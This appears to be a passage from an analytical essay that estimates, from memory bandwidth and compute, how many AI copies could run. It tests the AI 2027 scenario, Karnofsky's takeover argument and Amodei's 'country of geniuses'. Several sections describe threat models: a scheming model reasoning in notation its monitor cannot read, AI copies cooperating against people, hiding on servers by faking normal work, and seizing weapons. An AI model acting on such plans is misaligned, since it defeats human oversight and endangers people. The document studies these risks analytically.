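The reported cost suggests that the real system was larger. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". At $2 per H100-equivalent hour, running one rack for 88 hours costs about $32,000, so 16 racks would cost about $500,000. $5 million would pay for about 156 racks, or 1.6 per cent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

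But the executives may have meant what a customer would pay. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) calculates that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The 130 billion for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million, which also fits "millions". Either way, 10,000 agents working for several days used a small part of one company's hardware.

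### Supply, demand and rationing

In its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI expected the supply of tokens from a model like Kimi K2.6 to grow 3.4-fold a year, while demand grew about tenfold. It estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second, based on how software engineers use AI. There are about 30 million software engineers, and 47 per cent of developers in one survey used AI daily. The lower figure assumes that each daily user consumes about a million output tokens a day, as the average Meta employee does. The higher figure assumes 25 million, the amount of Kimi output that some Apple engineers could buy with their daily allowance of $300. That allowance is a maximum, so 4 billion is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

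At Epoch's growth rates, the higher demand figure would overtake supply in about a year and a half if all requests had 8,000 tokens of input, and in less than five months if they had 25,000. At 128,000 tokens, it is already eight times supply. If racks ran short requests only as fast as SemiAnalysis measured, they would produce about 1.8 billion tokens per second in total, and the higher demand figure would exceed supply at every input length.

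More recent data suggest that the two growth rates are closer together. Value the Markets' *Google's Token Processing* puts Google's monthly total at 480 trillion tokens in May 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion a year later, a nearly sevenfold increase rather than tenfold. Use of Google's models through its API has grown even more slowly. Customers processed 7 billion tokens per minute (Google, 2025), over 10 billion per minute one quarter later (Google's *Q4 earnings call*), and about 22 billion per minute by Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). That is a threefold rise in three quarters, or about 4.6-fold a year.

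Tokens are also an imperfect measure of demand. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* points out that token totals mostly reflect computing effort, so they can rise faster than people's use of the products.

Li found that the supply of computing for agent work grew 4.6-fold a year, faster than Epoch had assumed. At that rate, with demand growing sevenfold a year, the year and a half for short requests becomes almost four years. But supply may not keep growing so quickly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount added each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will eventually slow to match it.

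Some companies have already had to ration computing capacity. Epoch AI reported in May that Anthropic had reduced users' quotas during peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. By September, both Anthropic and Google were renting capacity from SpaceX, according to Epoch. OpenAI's discounts for work that can wait may also move demand away from busy periods.

The evidence from prices is mixed. Epoch predicted that a shortage would make large models more expensive. The output price of OpenAI's flagship rose from $30 per million tokens for GPT-5.5 in May to $50 for GPT-6 Astra in September, then fell to $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Each model was more capable than the last, so the rise may not be due to scarcity. For a fixed level of performance, prices have fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

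By October, Li and Bye were warning of the opposite problem, a glut. If only a fifth of the hardware they expect by the end of 2027 served paying customers at current API prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' revenues would reach only about $1 trillion by then, even if they kept growing fivefold a year. Companies would have to cut prices, use more of the chips for their own research, or leave some idle.

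## AI 2027's forecast of 300,000 copied researchers

AI 2027 is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain puts hundreds of thousands of copies of its best model to work on AI research, and progress becomes too fast for people to oversee. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimates how many copies such a company could run. It derives the number mainly from memory bandwidth and assumes that the company uses 6 per cent of its computing power to run AI researchers.

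| Quarter of 2027 | Inference chips | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Model size in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion |
| Second | 6,000 | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion |
| Third | 8,000 | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion |
| Fourth | 10,000 | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion |

Each of these copies is one session, because Dean counts them by multiplying the number of replicas by the average batch size. The scenario itself has fewer but faster copies, with 200,000 running at 30 times human thinking speed in March and 300,000 at 50 times in September.

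### How an imagined chip gives 300,000 copies

Dean expects the leading company to design its own inference chip by 2027, with help from its AI. The chip would be as large as 60 H100s and have 17.8 TB of HBM with a bandwidth of 720 TB per second. A footnote describes the memory as 360 stacks of 24 GB, which total only 8.6 TB. Stacks of 48 GB would give 17.3 TB, so the footnote probably lists half the intended capacity per stack.

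At 4 bits each, 10 trillion weights take up 5 TB. Dean reserves another 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for caches. The model has 250 layers and represents each token by 50,000 numbers per layer. For a context of 20,000 tokens, storing full keys and values would take:

20,000 × 250 × 50,000 × 2 × ½ byte = 250 GB

Only 44 such sessions would fit on a chip, but Dean gives 440 because, in another footnote, Dean multiplies the cache size by 0.1 to account for grouped-query attention, reducing it to 25 GB. This tenfold reduction is modest, since Llama 3.1 405B achieved a sixteenfold one in 2024. Dean's cache still takes 1.25 MB per token, about 36 times as much as Kimi K2.6's.

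With 440 sessions, a chip reads 16 TB per step and gives each session 45 tokens per second. Four thousand chips could run 1.76 million sessions at that speed. Dean chose fewer, faster copies and does not show the working for the result, but one arrangement reproduces it. If each replica is spread over four chips and serves 300 sessions, the time per token is:

(5 TB + 300 × 0.025 TB) ÷ (4 × 720 TB per second) = 4.3 milliseconds

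That is 230 tokens per second, and 1,000 such replicas give 300,000 copies.

This calculation leaves out arithmetic, which is nearly as tight a limit. A dense model with 10 trillion weights does 20 trillion calculations per token, so all the copies together need 1.4 × 10²¹ calculations per second. Dean rates the 4,000 chips as equal to 400,000 H100s, which can do about 0.8 × 10²¹ per second at 8 bits. If the imagined chip is twice as fast at 4 bits, the copies need 87 per cent of its rated speed, compared with the 65 per cent that Epoch measured on real hardware. A mixture of experts would need less arithmetic. In Dean's example, a model with 2.5 trillion active weights and 20 trillion in total counts as a 10-trillion model. But its weights would take 10 TB, and reading them would lower the speed to 165 tokens per second.

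The forecast's summary gives about 1 million copies at the end of 2027, each writing 500 words per second, or 50 times human thinking speed. The table gives 600,000 copies at about 320 words per second each, so the summary implies 2.6 times as much total output from the same 6 per cent. Dean does not explain the difference, but a smaller cache could account for it. Ten thousand chips could run 600,000 copies of the smaller model at roughly the table's speed if each copy still had a 25 GB cache, or a million at the summary's speed if the cache were a third as large.

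### What longer contexts do to the count

A context of 20,000 tokens is short for research, about a seventh of the median input in SemiAnalysis' coding sessions. With 200,000 tokens and Dean's cache per token, each copy needs 250 GB, so 300,000 copies need 75 PB. The 4,000 chips have 71 PB of memory in total, which must also hold the model's weights.

| Context length | Cache per session | Copies that fit | Copies at 230 tokens per second |
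|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens | 25 GB | 2.4 million | 300,000 |
| 200,000 tokens | 250 GB | 236,000 | 30,000 |

The table keeps four chips per replica and Dean's reserved memory. Memory bandwidth reduces the number of copies more than memory capacity does. The chips could hold 236,000 long sessions, but each would get only about 45 tokens per second, because every step would read nearly all the memory. At the original speed, the chips could run only a tenth of the copies.

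Better attention designs can undo this loss. With latent attention like Kimi's, a 250-layer model would need a 29 GB cache for 200,000 tokens, about what Dean allows for 20,000 tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro's design, scaled up to 250 layers, would need about 4 GB. It also fits the forecast better, because the forecast leaves almost no spare arithmetic. If Dean's model had attention heads of the usual size, latent attention over 200,000 tokens would take about twice as much arithmetic as the weights do. The forecast of 300,000 copies is therefore incompatible with long contexts if the model uses the cache Dean assumed, but a company in 2027 could use a smaller one.

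### The forecast's hardware and supply in late 2026

The forecast does not depend on the imagined chip, because NVIDIA's racks could supply the same bandwidth. A Vera Rubin rack of 72 chips has slightly more memory than Dean's chip and, at 1,382 TB per second, nearly twice the bandwidth. About 2,100 of these racks would match the bandwidth of the 4,000 chips. So would 5,000 of the older GB200 or GB300 racks, which is about a tenth of the number NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025. That bandwidth is about 4 per cent of the total that Epoch AI estimates manufacturers have shipped with AI chips since 2022. These comparisons use rated speeds. At the 30 per cent efficiency of real Kimi runs, the company would need more than three times as many racks.

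Dean underestimated the chip's cost. Dean estimated that one chip would cost around $400,000 to make, mostly for memory, and $600,000 in total to own. At TrendForce's forecast average price for 2027, 17.8 TB of HBM alone would cost about $527,000, more than Dean's estimate for making the whole chip.

The supply forecasts have held up better. In the next table, the later HBM figures come from TrendForce. The world stock comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and the growth in chip sales from its *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's capacity and reported OpenAI's plans for spending and power.

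| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | more than 15 million |
| Yearly growth in computing power sold | 2.3- to 2.4-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Growth in HBM output, 2027 | 1.65-fold | 1.5- to 1.6-fold |
| Leading company's chips, 2025 | 1 million on average | OpenAI: 1.74 million at year end |
| Leading company's spending on compute, 2026 | $30 billion | OpenAI: $50 billion planned |
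| Leading company's power, end of 2027 | about 10 GW | OpenAI: "low double-digit" GW |

Anthropic is spending at a similar rate, using nearly $10 billion for computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Dean expected the wafer-scale chip to hold 72 GB by 2027, but it still holds 44 GB, which is one clear miss in the forecast.

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times. A note added to *AI 2027* in July 2025 made the median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved the median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the group's newer scenario, *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did not intervene, compared with December 2027 in *AI 2027*.

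The group also expects computing power to grow somewhat more slowly than it did in 2025, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on the group's unpublished work. But a later date makes the number of copies easier to reach, because even with slower growth, companies would have far more memory in 2029 than in early 2027.

### From a large workforce to lost oversight

In the scenario, people lose oversight of AI research in stages. In March 2027, OpenBrain's model Agent-3 automates coding. AI 2027 equates 200,000 copies of Agent-3 with 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, and says they speed up algorithmic progress fourfold. By June, the speedup reaches tenfold, and most human staff can no longer contribute. The best researchers still matter, since removing all the people would slow research by half, but they spend most of their time trying to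 keep up with the results.

In September, 300,000 copies of a better model, Agent-4, make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and the people at OpenBrain "can barely follow along". Agent-4's training rewarded success at research more reliably than honesty, so its goals differ from OpenBrain's and it is willing to scheme against the company. Its main overseer, Agent-3, is less capable and cannot understand the internal notation Agent-4 reasons in.

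The copies would write too much for people to check, even if memory limits cut their number tenfold. In Dean's first-quarter forecast, 300,000 copies write about 52 million words per second. At 240 words per minute, 13 million people would have to read without a break to keep up. If each copy had ten times the context and only a tenth as many could run, it would still take 1.3 million people. Dean therefore assigns the checking to other models and sets aside 3 to 4 per cent of the company's computing power for it. That is enough for a model that needs a tenth of the computing power to read about half of all input and output. The danger depends mostly on whether this weaker model can recognise a stronger model's deception, which more memory would not guarantee.

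The number of copies matters more for the speed of progress, but the scenario still relies mainly on better researchers. Between March and September, the total amount of AI thinking rises 2.5-fold, from 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed to 300,000 at 50 times, while the rate of algorithmic progress rises more than twelvefold. Most of the increase in the rate of progress must come from Agent-4 being more capable than Agent-3, which the memory calculation does not cover.

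### Trading copies for speed

The same chips can run many slow copies or a few fast ones. The next table applies Dean's method to the 4,000 chips of early 2027, assuming 20,000-token contexts.

| Chips per replica | Sessions per replica | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 1.76 million | 45 | 79 million |
| 4 | 300 | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million |
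| 10 | 100 | 40,000 | 960 | 38 million |
| 10 | 10 | 4,000 | 1,350 | 5 million |

Running fewer copies makes each one faster, and at first total output falls only slightly. Cutting the number of copies from 1.76 million to 300,000 makes each one five times as fast and lowers total output by 13 per cent. Cutting it further to 4,000 makes each one about six times as fast again but lowers total output by more than 90 per cent, because each read of the weights then serves so few sessions.

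Dean guesses that a company would value the number of copies and their speed about equally in 2027. In the forecast, the balance shifts towards speed in 2028, as each additional copy adds less to the research than the last.

The highest speeds are doubtful because Dean assumes that communication between chips causes no delay. Epoch found a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step for Kimi's 61 layers. If that delay grows with the number of layers, a 250-layer model would lose 20 milliseconds per step and could write no more than 150 tokens per second, even with speculative decoding at three tokens per step. Davies and colleagues assume a shorter delay, which would come to about 1.1 milliseconds for 250 layers. With Dean's 300,000 copies, that would allow about 180 steps per second, and more than 230 tokens per second with speculative decoding. The forecast's speed therefore requires much shorter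 communication delays than Epoch measured, or a model with fewer layers.

### How far research divides into parallel parts

A large workforce speeds up research only if its members can do different useful things at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that forecasters have left this condition out of their models. Duplicate factories can double the output of goods, but a second research team adds no new discovery if it only repeats the first team's.

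Standard growth models do allow for diminishing returns, so doubling the number of researchers may less than double the rate of progress. But they assume that every further doubling helps by the same proportion, without end. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory that wants to double its productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it, because someone has to find each improvement, install it and test it before the next round can begin. Trammell therefore adds a ceiling:

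effective research effort = the smaller of (research effort available) and (research effort that current methods can divide and combine)

This works like the two-limit rule for chips, in which the scarcer resource determines the speed. Trammell calls methods that raise the ceiling "parallelization technology". They include accurate simulators, which let engineers test many changes at once, and Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents.

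What happens after AI automates research then depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as effective research effort, progress accelerates as the standard models predict.
- If it rises faster than technology in general but more slowly than research effort, progress still accelerates, but over a longer period.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continued acceleration.

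Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, but that this could change if their number suddenly grew a thousandfold.

AI teams have some advantages over human ones. New copies can start with the same knowledge and context and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a lot, but only once. AI researchers also will not leave to found competitors, and each can become more capable over time.

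The copied researchers' main weakness is that they think alike. Trammell writes that even if every instance of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, their shared biases would hold them back, since a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Memory limits make this problem worse because similar copies need the least memory. Suppose that the 300 sessions on one of Dean's replicas are forks of a single agent, each with 180,000 tokens of shared history and 20,000 tokens of its own. The shared history is stored once and takes 225 GB, and all 300 caches together take about 7.7 TB. Three hundred unrelated agents with contexts of the same length would need 75 TB, more than the replica's four chips can hold. A company short of memory would therefore have a reason to run copies that share most of their history, and those copies are more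 likely to have the same ideas and repeat each other's mistakes.

### Experiments need most of the chips

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Dean expects OpenBrain, the leading company, to use 14 per cent of its computing power for experiments in early 2027 and 35 per cent by the end of the year, while the share for running copies stays at 6 per cent. Dean reasons that a larger share for copies would produce more research labour than the company could use and leave too little computing power for experiments. On this view, OpenBrain would not run many more copies even if it had the memory for them.

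By Dean's figures, the copies would have little computing power for experiments relative to how much they think. OpenAI used an average of about 10,000 H100s for experiments in 2024, or 10 for each of the 1,000 employees Dean assumes. In early 2027, 14 per cent of 7 million H100-equivalents would give each of the 300,000 copies about 3.3. Each copy would also think about 17 times as fast as a person, so for the same amount of thinking it would have about a fiftieth as much computing power for experiments. It would have to think much longer about each experiment before running it, or run much smaller ones.

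*AI 2027* accepts that a shortage of computing power for experiments would limit its 300,000 copies of Agent-4 to speeding up algorithmic progress by "only" about 50 times. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* defends this speed-up on the ground that AI research happens inside data centres, where it avoids most of the physical obstacles that would slow automation elsewhere, such as the time it takes to build factories.

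But training runs also take time. Trammell points out that some calculations in each run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening a single run takes better technology, such as faster chips. If an idea needs three successive week-long experiments, 300,000 copies need at least three weeks to test it, unless they find a way to learn the same from shorter runs.

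Good judgement about which experiments to run could make up for some of the shortage. The scenario's rapid progress after June depends heavily on AI acquiring this skill, which AI 2027 describes as hard to train because research takes so long to produce results.

### Smaller models of equal ability

Dean's strongest reply to the objection that memory will run short is that models will shrink. In the forecast, the most capable model falls from 10 trillion to 2 trillion weights during 2027 while becoming far more intelligent, which cuts the memory for its weights from 5 TB to 1 TB. Dean attributes this shrinkage to algorithmic progress made by the AI researchers. The figure of 600,000 copies at the end of the year therefore depends partly on the speed-up that the copies are supposed to help explain. The figure of 300,000 copies in the first quarter depends less on it.

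The amount of hardware needed depends heavily on the model's size. At the efficiencies Epoch measured, and with speculative decoding at 2.49 tokens per step, one GB200 rack could run about 113 sessions of Kimi K2.6 at 230 tokens per second, each with 128,000 tokens of context. A company would need about 2,650 racks, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, to run 300,000 sessions, not counting the hardware needed to process new input. That is close to the 400,000 that Dean sets aside for early 2027, and about 28 per cent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

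A leading company could run 300,000 fast sessions with long contexts on existing hardware if the model were no larger than Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 cannot do the work of Agent-3, and it is unclear how soon a model of its size could. The price of a given level of performance is falling rapidly, which suggests that developers keep finding ways to run equally capable models on less hardware, although cheaper chips and competition also lower prices.

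### AI-run research in 2026

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is the largest published example of AI research in 2026. OpenAI passed the best ideas from one group of agents to another, which is a parallelization method in Trammell's sense. The method worked with about 10,000 agents, a thirtieth of the number in Dean's forecast.

But mathematics avoids two of the obstacles in the scenario. It needs no training runs, so the agents did not have to compete with experiments for chips. A computer can also check a finished proof, no matter how many tokens the agents wrote to find it. Some goals in AI research are easy to measure, such as training a model to the same score in less time. But no comparable test can establish that a new model is honest, and oversight fails on this point in the scenario.

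Everyday work with agents is still far from the scale of the forecast. If each person kept two and a half agents busy around the clock, as OpenAI's heaviest users did by June 2026, 120,000 people would be needed to occupy 300,000 agents. To use that many, a company would need agents that can choose and assign most of the work themselves, as Agent-3 does in the scenario.

OpenAI has also not published a comparison with a smaller group of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, so we don't know how much the last few thousand agents contributed. Trammell proposes measuring this for AI research by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. The results would show at what number additional agents start to mostly duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools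 raise that number.

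## The argument that copies could overpower people by number

The copies in *AI 2027* are dangerous because they speed up research inside one company. An older argument relies on the number of copies alone. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made it in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He argues that even AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity, because there could be hundreds of millions of them. He bases that number on the computing power needed for training and doesn't account for memory.

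By "defeat", Karnofsky means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The essay does not argue that they would want to. It supposes that they do, for whatever reason, and asks whether they would succeed. The argument has six premises:

1. An AI can do more or less any intellectual task that a person working remotely can do.
2. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so the computing power that trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.
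3. The copies earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same hardware, so their number could reach billions.
4. They cooperate against people, as do most of the AIs that people would turn to for help.
5. They obtain servers that people cannot shut down, for example through human allies or by faking normal work on a company's machines.
6. A population with human skills, roughly as large as humanity or larger, can then build or take over enough weapons to win.

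Karnofsky supports the last premise by analogy, arguing that we should worry if a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet tried to bring down our civilisation over the internet, even though they could not touch anything here. He also doubts that a balance of power between companies or governments would help, since the AIs on every side might cooperate with each other. Warning signs might not help either, because revolutions can break out quickly once people see a chance of winning.

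### Dividing training by running cost

Karnofsky gets the figure of several hundred million by division, assuming that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. He adapted both numbers from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing needs of advanced AI partly by comparison with the brain.

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

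That is enough for 300 million copies for a year, which Karnofsky puts at 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky chose these inputs for a scenario where human-level AI arrives fairly early, around 2036. The compute needed to run each copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and the training run is ten times as large as Cotra's central forecast for 2036 would allow. With Cotra's central figures for both, the division gives only 3 million copies. But Karnofsky expects Cotra's central assumptions as a whole, under which human-level AI arrives later, to give a higher number.

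Lukas Finnveden replaced the guess about running cost with a formula in the 2023 post *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized*. A model with *p* weights needs *k* × *p* calculations to process one token, where *k* is about 2. Training takes three times as many per token. Under the "Chinchilla" rule, named after a DeepMind model, developers train on *m* = 20 tokens per weight, so the whole run takes 3*kmp*² calculations. If it lasts *N* seconds, the same chips can afterwards produce:

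tokens per second = (3 × *k* × *m* × *p*² ÷ *N*) ÷ (*k* × *p*) = 3 × *m* × *p* ÷ *N*

Training compute grows with the square of a model's size, while the compute needed to run the model grows only in proportion to its size, so the cluster used to train a larger model can run more copies of it. Finnveden estimates that a quarter of the world's AI chips at the time could have trained a model of 11 trillion weights in a year. The same chips could then have produced 23 million tokens per second, or about 500,000 streams at 50 tokens per second each. Finnveden cautions in a footnote that many of those chips would not have enough memory to run such a model efficiently.

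Finnveden's formula implies that Karnofsky's copies might run slowly. Under the Chinchilla rule, 10³⁰ calculations would train a dense model of about 91 trillion weights. If training took a year, the same chips could produce about 174 million tokens per second, which is 0.6 per second for each of 300 million copies. Epoch AI estimates that human thought runs at about 8 tokens per second, and at that speed the chips could run only 21 million copies. They could run more copies of a mixture-of-experts model.

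Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate for GPT-4. Its training cluster could produce about 3 million tokens per second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. Davidson expected the number of copies to grow tenfold with each new generation of GPT.

These estimates depend on how the computing resources needed to run each copy change as training runs grow. If a developer trained a model in 2030 with 1.9 × 10²⁹ calculations over 100 days, the training cluster would perform 2.2 × 10²² calculations per second. The table below shows how many copies that cluster could run. In the first and last rows, each copy writes ten words per second.

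| Assumed cost of running one copy | Copies |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to training cost, starting from GPT-3 | 7,800 |
| 10¹⁵ calculations per second, one estimate for the human brain | 22 million |
| 10¹⁴ calculations per second, as Karnofsky assumes | 220 million |
| Stays the same as for GPT-4 | 6.1 billion |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes roughly the last assumption, because GPT-4 cost no more to use than GPT-3 had at its release. His own forecast is lower, perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. The size of a training run is therefore a poor guide to the number of copies unless the cost of running each copy is also known.

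### Why memory changes the calculation

In April 2024, a writer using the name devrandom estimated the number of copies from measured speeds in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*. A compute overhang exists if there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AIs when the software for them arrives. Meta had trained Llama 3 70B on about 24,000 H100s, each of which could generate about 2,000 tokens per second with the finished model. At 40 tokens per second per copy, the cluster could run:

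2,000 ÷ 40 × 24,000 = 1.2 million copies

The measured speed already reflects memory bandwidth, but only for the context length used in the measurement. At 16 bits, Llama 3 70B needs about 0.33 MB of cache per token. If each group of eight H100s held one set of weights, it would have about 500 GB left for cache. Divided among 400 copies, that is enough for about 3,800 tokens each. If each copy needed 128,000 tokens, only about 12 would fit in a group, or 36,000 on the whole cluster.

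A reader made the same objection in the comments on devrandom's post. Training resembles prefill rather than decode, so a cluster fast enough to train a model may lack the memory to run as many copies as its calculation speed would allow. The reader estimated that a million copies of a model with 100 trillion weights would need about 10 million GPUs, even if each copy's cache were only 1 per cent the size of the weights.

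That 1 per cent is close to the ratio for Kimi K2.6 at 128,000 tokens, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's ratio is below 0.1 per cent. Caches also don't necessarily grow with the weights, as the comparison of Kimi K3 with K2.6 showed.

### Counting copies on 100,000 GPUs

A cluster of 100,000 GB200 GPUs fills about 1,400 racks. By the earlier bandwidth estimate, each rack can run about 980 sessions of Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens per second, each with 128,000 tokens of context. The cluster can therefore run about 1.4 million sessions at once.

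This is far fewer than 300 million, mainly because the cluster is much smaller than the one Karnofsky's argument requires. If the cluster trained models at 40 per cent of its rated 8-bit speed, it would perform 2 × 10²⁰ calculations per second. At Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ calculations per second for each copy, it could run 2 million copies, which is close to the memory estimate. To complete 10³⁰ calculations in a year, a developer would need about 220,000 GB200 racks, eight times as many as NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025. By the memory estimate, those racks could run about 215 million sessions of Kimi K2.6.

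The two methods agree partly by luck. A Kimi session of this length needs only about 4 × 10¹³ calculations per second, less than half of what Karnofsky assumes. If calculation were the only limit, the 100,000 GPUs could run about 8 million sessions, so memory bandwidth cuts the number to about a sixth of that.

The next table shows how the count for 100,000 GPUs changes with context length, speed and model size. The counts include the fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step, which lowers the starting figure from 1.4 million to 1.1 million. The last column assumes that speculative decoding yields 2.49 tokens per step and that checking the guesses takes no extra time.

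| Model and session | Copies without speculative decoding | Copies with it |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, 128,000 tokens, 35 tokens per second | 1.1 million | 3.4 million |
| Context of 32,000 tokens | 4.4 million | 13.5 million |
| Context of 1 million tokens | 140,000 | 430,000 |
| Speed of 100 tokens per second | 110,000 | 910,000 |
| 10 trillion weights, same cache | none | 2 million |

The first human-level AI may well be larger than Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI infers from prices is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship in spring 2026. A single rack running a model with 10 trillion weights cannot reach 35 tokens per second without speculative decoding, because reading the weights alone takes 29 milliseconds per step. All the figures also assume that the server keeps each session's cache. If the copies had to process 128,000 new tokens for every 1,000 they wrote, the cluster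 could run only about 360,000 copies.

### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a smaller but more capable population in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Each AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work on its own for days or weeks. The chips used to train the model could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and expects clusters to be large enough for this by about 2027.

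To explain the danger, Amodei asks how a national security adviser should respond to a new country of 50 million such geniuses, each able to take ten mental actions for every one of ours. The 50 million figure is part of the thought experiment, and the forecast itself is for "millions" of copies.

Memory limits would allow the lower end of this scenario. At ten times the speed of human thought, or about 83 tokens per second, a GB200 rack using speculative decoding could run about 850 sessions of Kimi K2.6, each with 128,000 tokens of context. Five million sessions would need about 5,900 racks, or roughly 60 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Fifty million would need 59,000 racks, more than all the GB200 and GB300 racks NVIDIA had sold by the end of that year. Kimi K2.6 is not a genius in Amodei's sense, and a larger model would need more racks for the same number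 of sessions.

Running copies at a hundred times human speed is much harder. Each token would have to arrive within 1.2 milliseconds, but a step on these racks takes more than 5 milliseconds. Cerebras wafers are fast enough, but the hardware costs about $195,000 per long session. A million copies would therefore cost around $195 billion. As Amodei points out, the copies might still have to wait for the physical world or for other software.

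In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that such a country was likely if AI kept improving with computing power at the established rate for only another year or two. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up.

### Which premises depend on memory

Memory limits directly affect Karnofsky's second premise, the initial number of copies. They also affect two assumptions behind his comparison of each copy to a remote worker, which are that the copy remembers its work and that it works at a useful speed. A context of 128,000 tokens holds about four hours of human thought at Epoch's rate. A copy with a longer task would have to keep notes in files, which don't need fast memory, and would lose anything it didn't write down.

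The first premise, human-level ability, does not depend on memory, but the way an AI reaches that level affects how much memory it needs. Finnveden expects the first AIs that contribute more to AI research than people do to rely on long reasoning, division of work and many attempts, with each token worth less than a second of a human researcher's thought. If the extra tokens make an AI take ten times as long as a person to do the same task, a million copies do the work of 100,000 people. Long reasoning also takes up more of the cache, so fewer copies fit in memory.

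Because the copies would depend on many mediocre steps, they could be easier to control. Finnveden argues that people could check individual steps, since few would contain a leap a person could not have made. That advantage could disappear if developers trained whole groups of AIs together, because the AIs might learn to communicate in ways people cannot read. Finnveden also expects more capable AIs to follow soon afterwards.

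The fourth premise, that the copies would share an aim, does not depend on memory. For Amodei, the deciding question is whether the AIs would choose to take over. He does not think training inevitably makes AIs seek power, but considers the risk real because developers cannot yet reliably control how their models behave. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that a few companies with a million copies of each of their best models would amount to "basically 10 minds", since copies of one model share its values.

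A shortage of memory would give developers another reason to keep copies identical. If each copy of Kimi K2.6 had its own separately trained weights, it would need 500 GB for the weights and 4.5 GB for its cache. The 100,000 GPUs could then hold only about 37,000 copies. Developers can avoid most of this extra memory use by giving copies small add-ons to shared weights, or by training a few specialised versions that large groups of copies share.

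Copies with identical weights do not necessarily work well together. Devrandom argues that developers can give every copy the same new training at once, and that each copy can understand what the others write. Commenters on the post replied that training a model on one task can make it worse at others, and that a varied group of people might achieve more than a million copies with the same blind spots.

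The fifth premise concerns access to money, allies and safe servers, which depends mostly on security and persuasion. But memory affects how easily a large population of AIs could hide. Karnofsky suggests that a huge number of them might fit in a fairly small space, perhaps underground. At about 120 kilowatts per rack, running 1.4 million Kimi sessions would take roughly 170 megawatts, as much as a large data centre uses. Copies on seized or rented machines would be more scattered.

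### Whether a million copies would be enough

One reply to the memory objection is that an attack might not need hundreds of millions of copies. A population of 1.4 million copies that never slept would work as many hours as 5.9 million full-time employees. By Karnofsky's comparisons, the copies would number at least four times the staff of Google or Intel. But they would equal only about 0.03 per cent of the world's working-age population.

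A million copies would be far too few for Karnofsky's sixth premise, which requires a population comparable to humanity. An argument that a million would be enough has to depend instead on the copies' skill, speed, secrecy or coordination. Amodei's argument does this by assuming that every copy is a genius.

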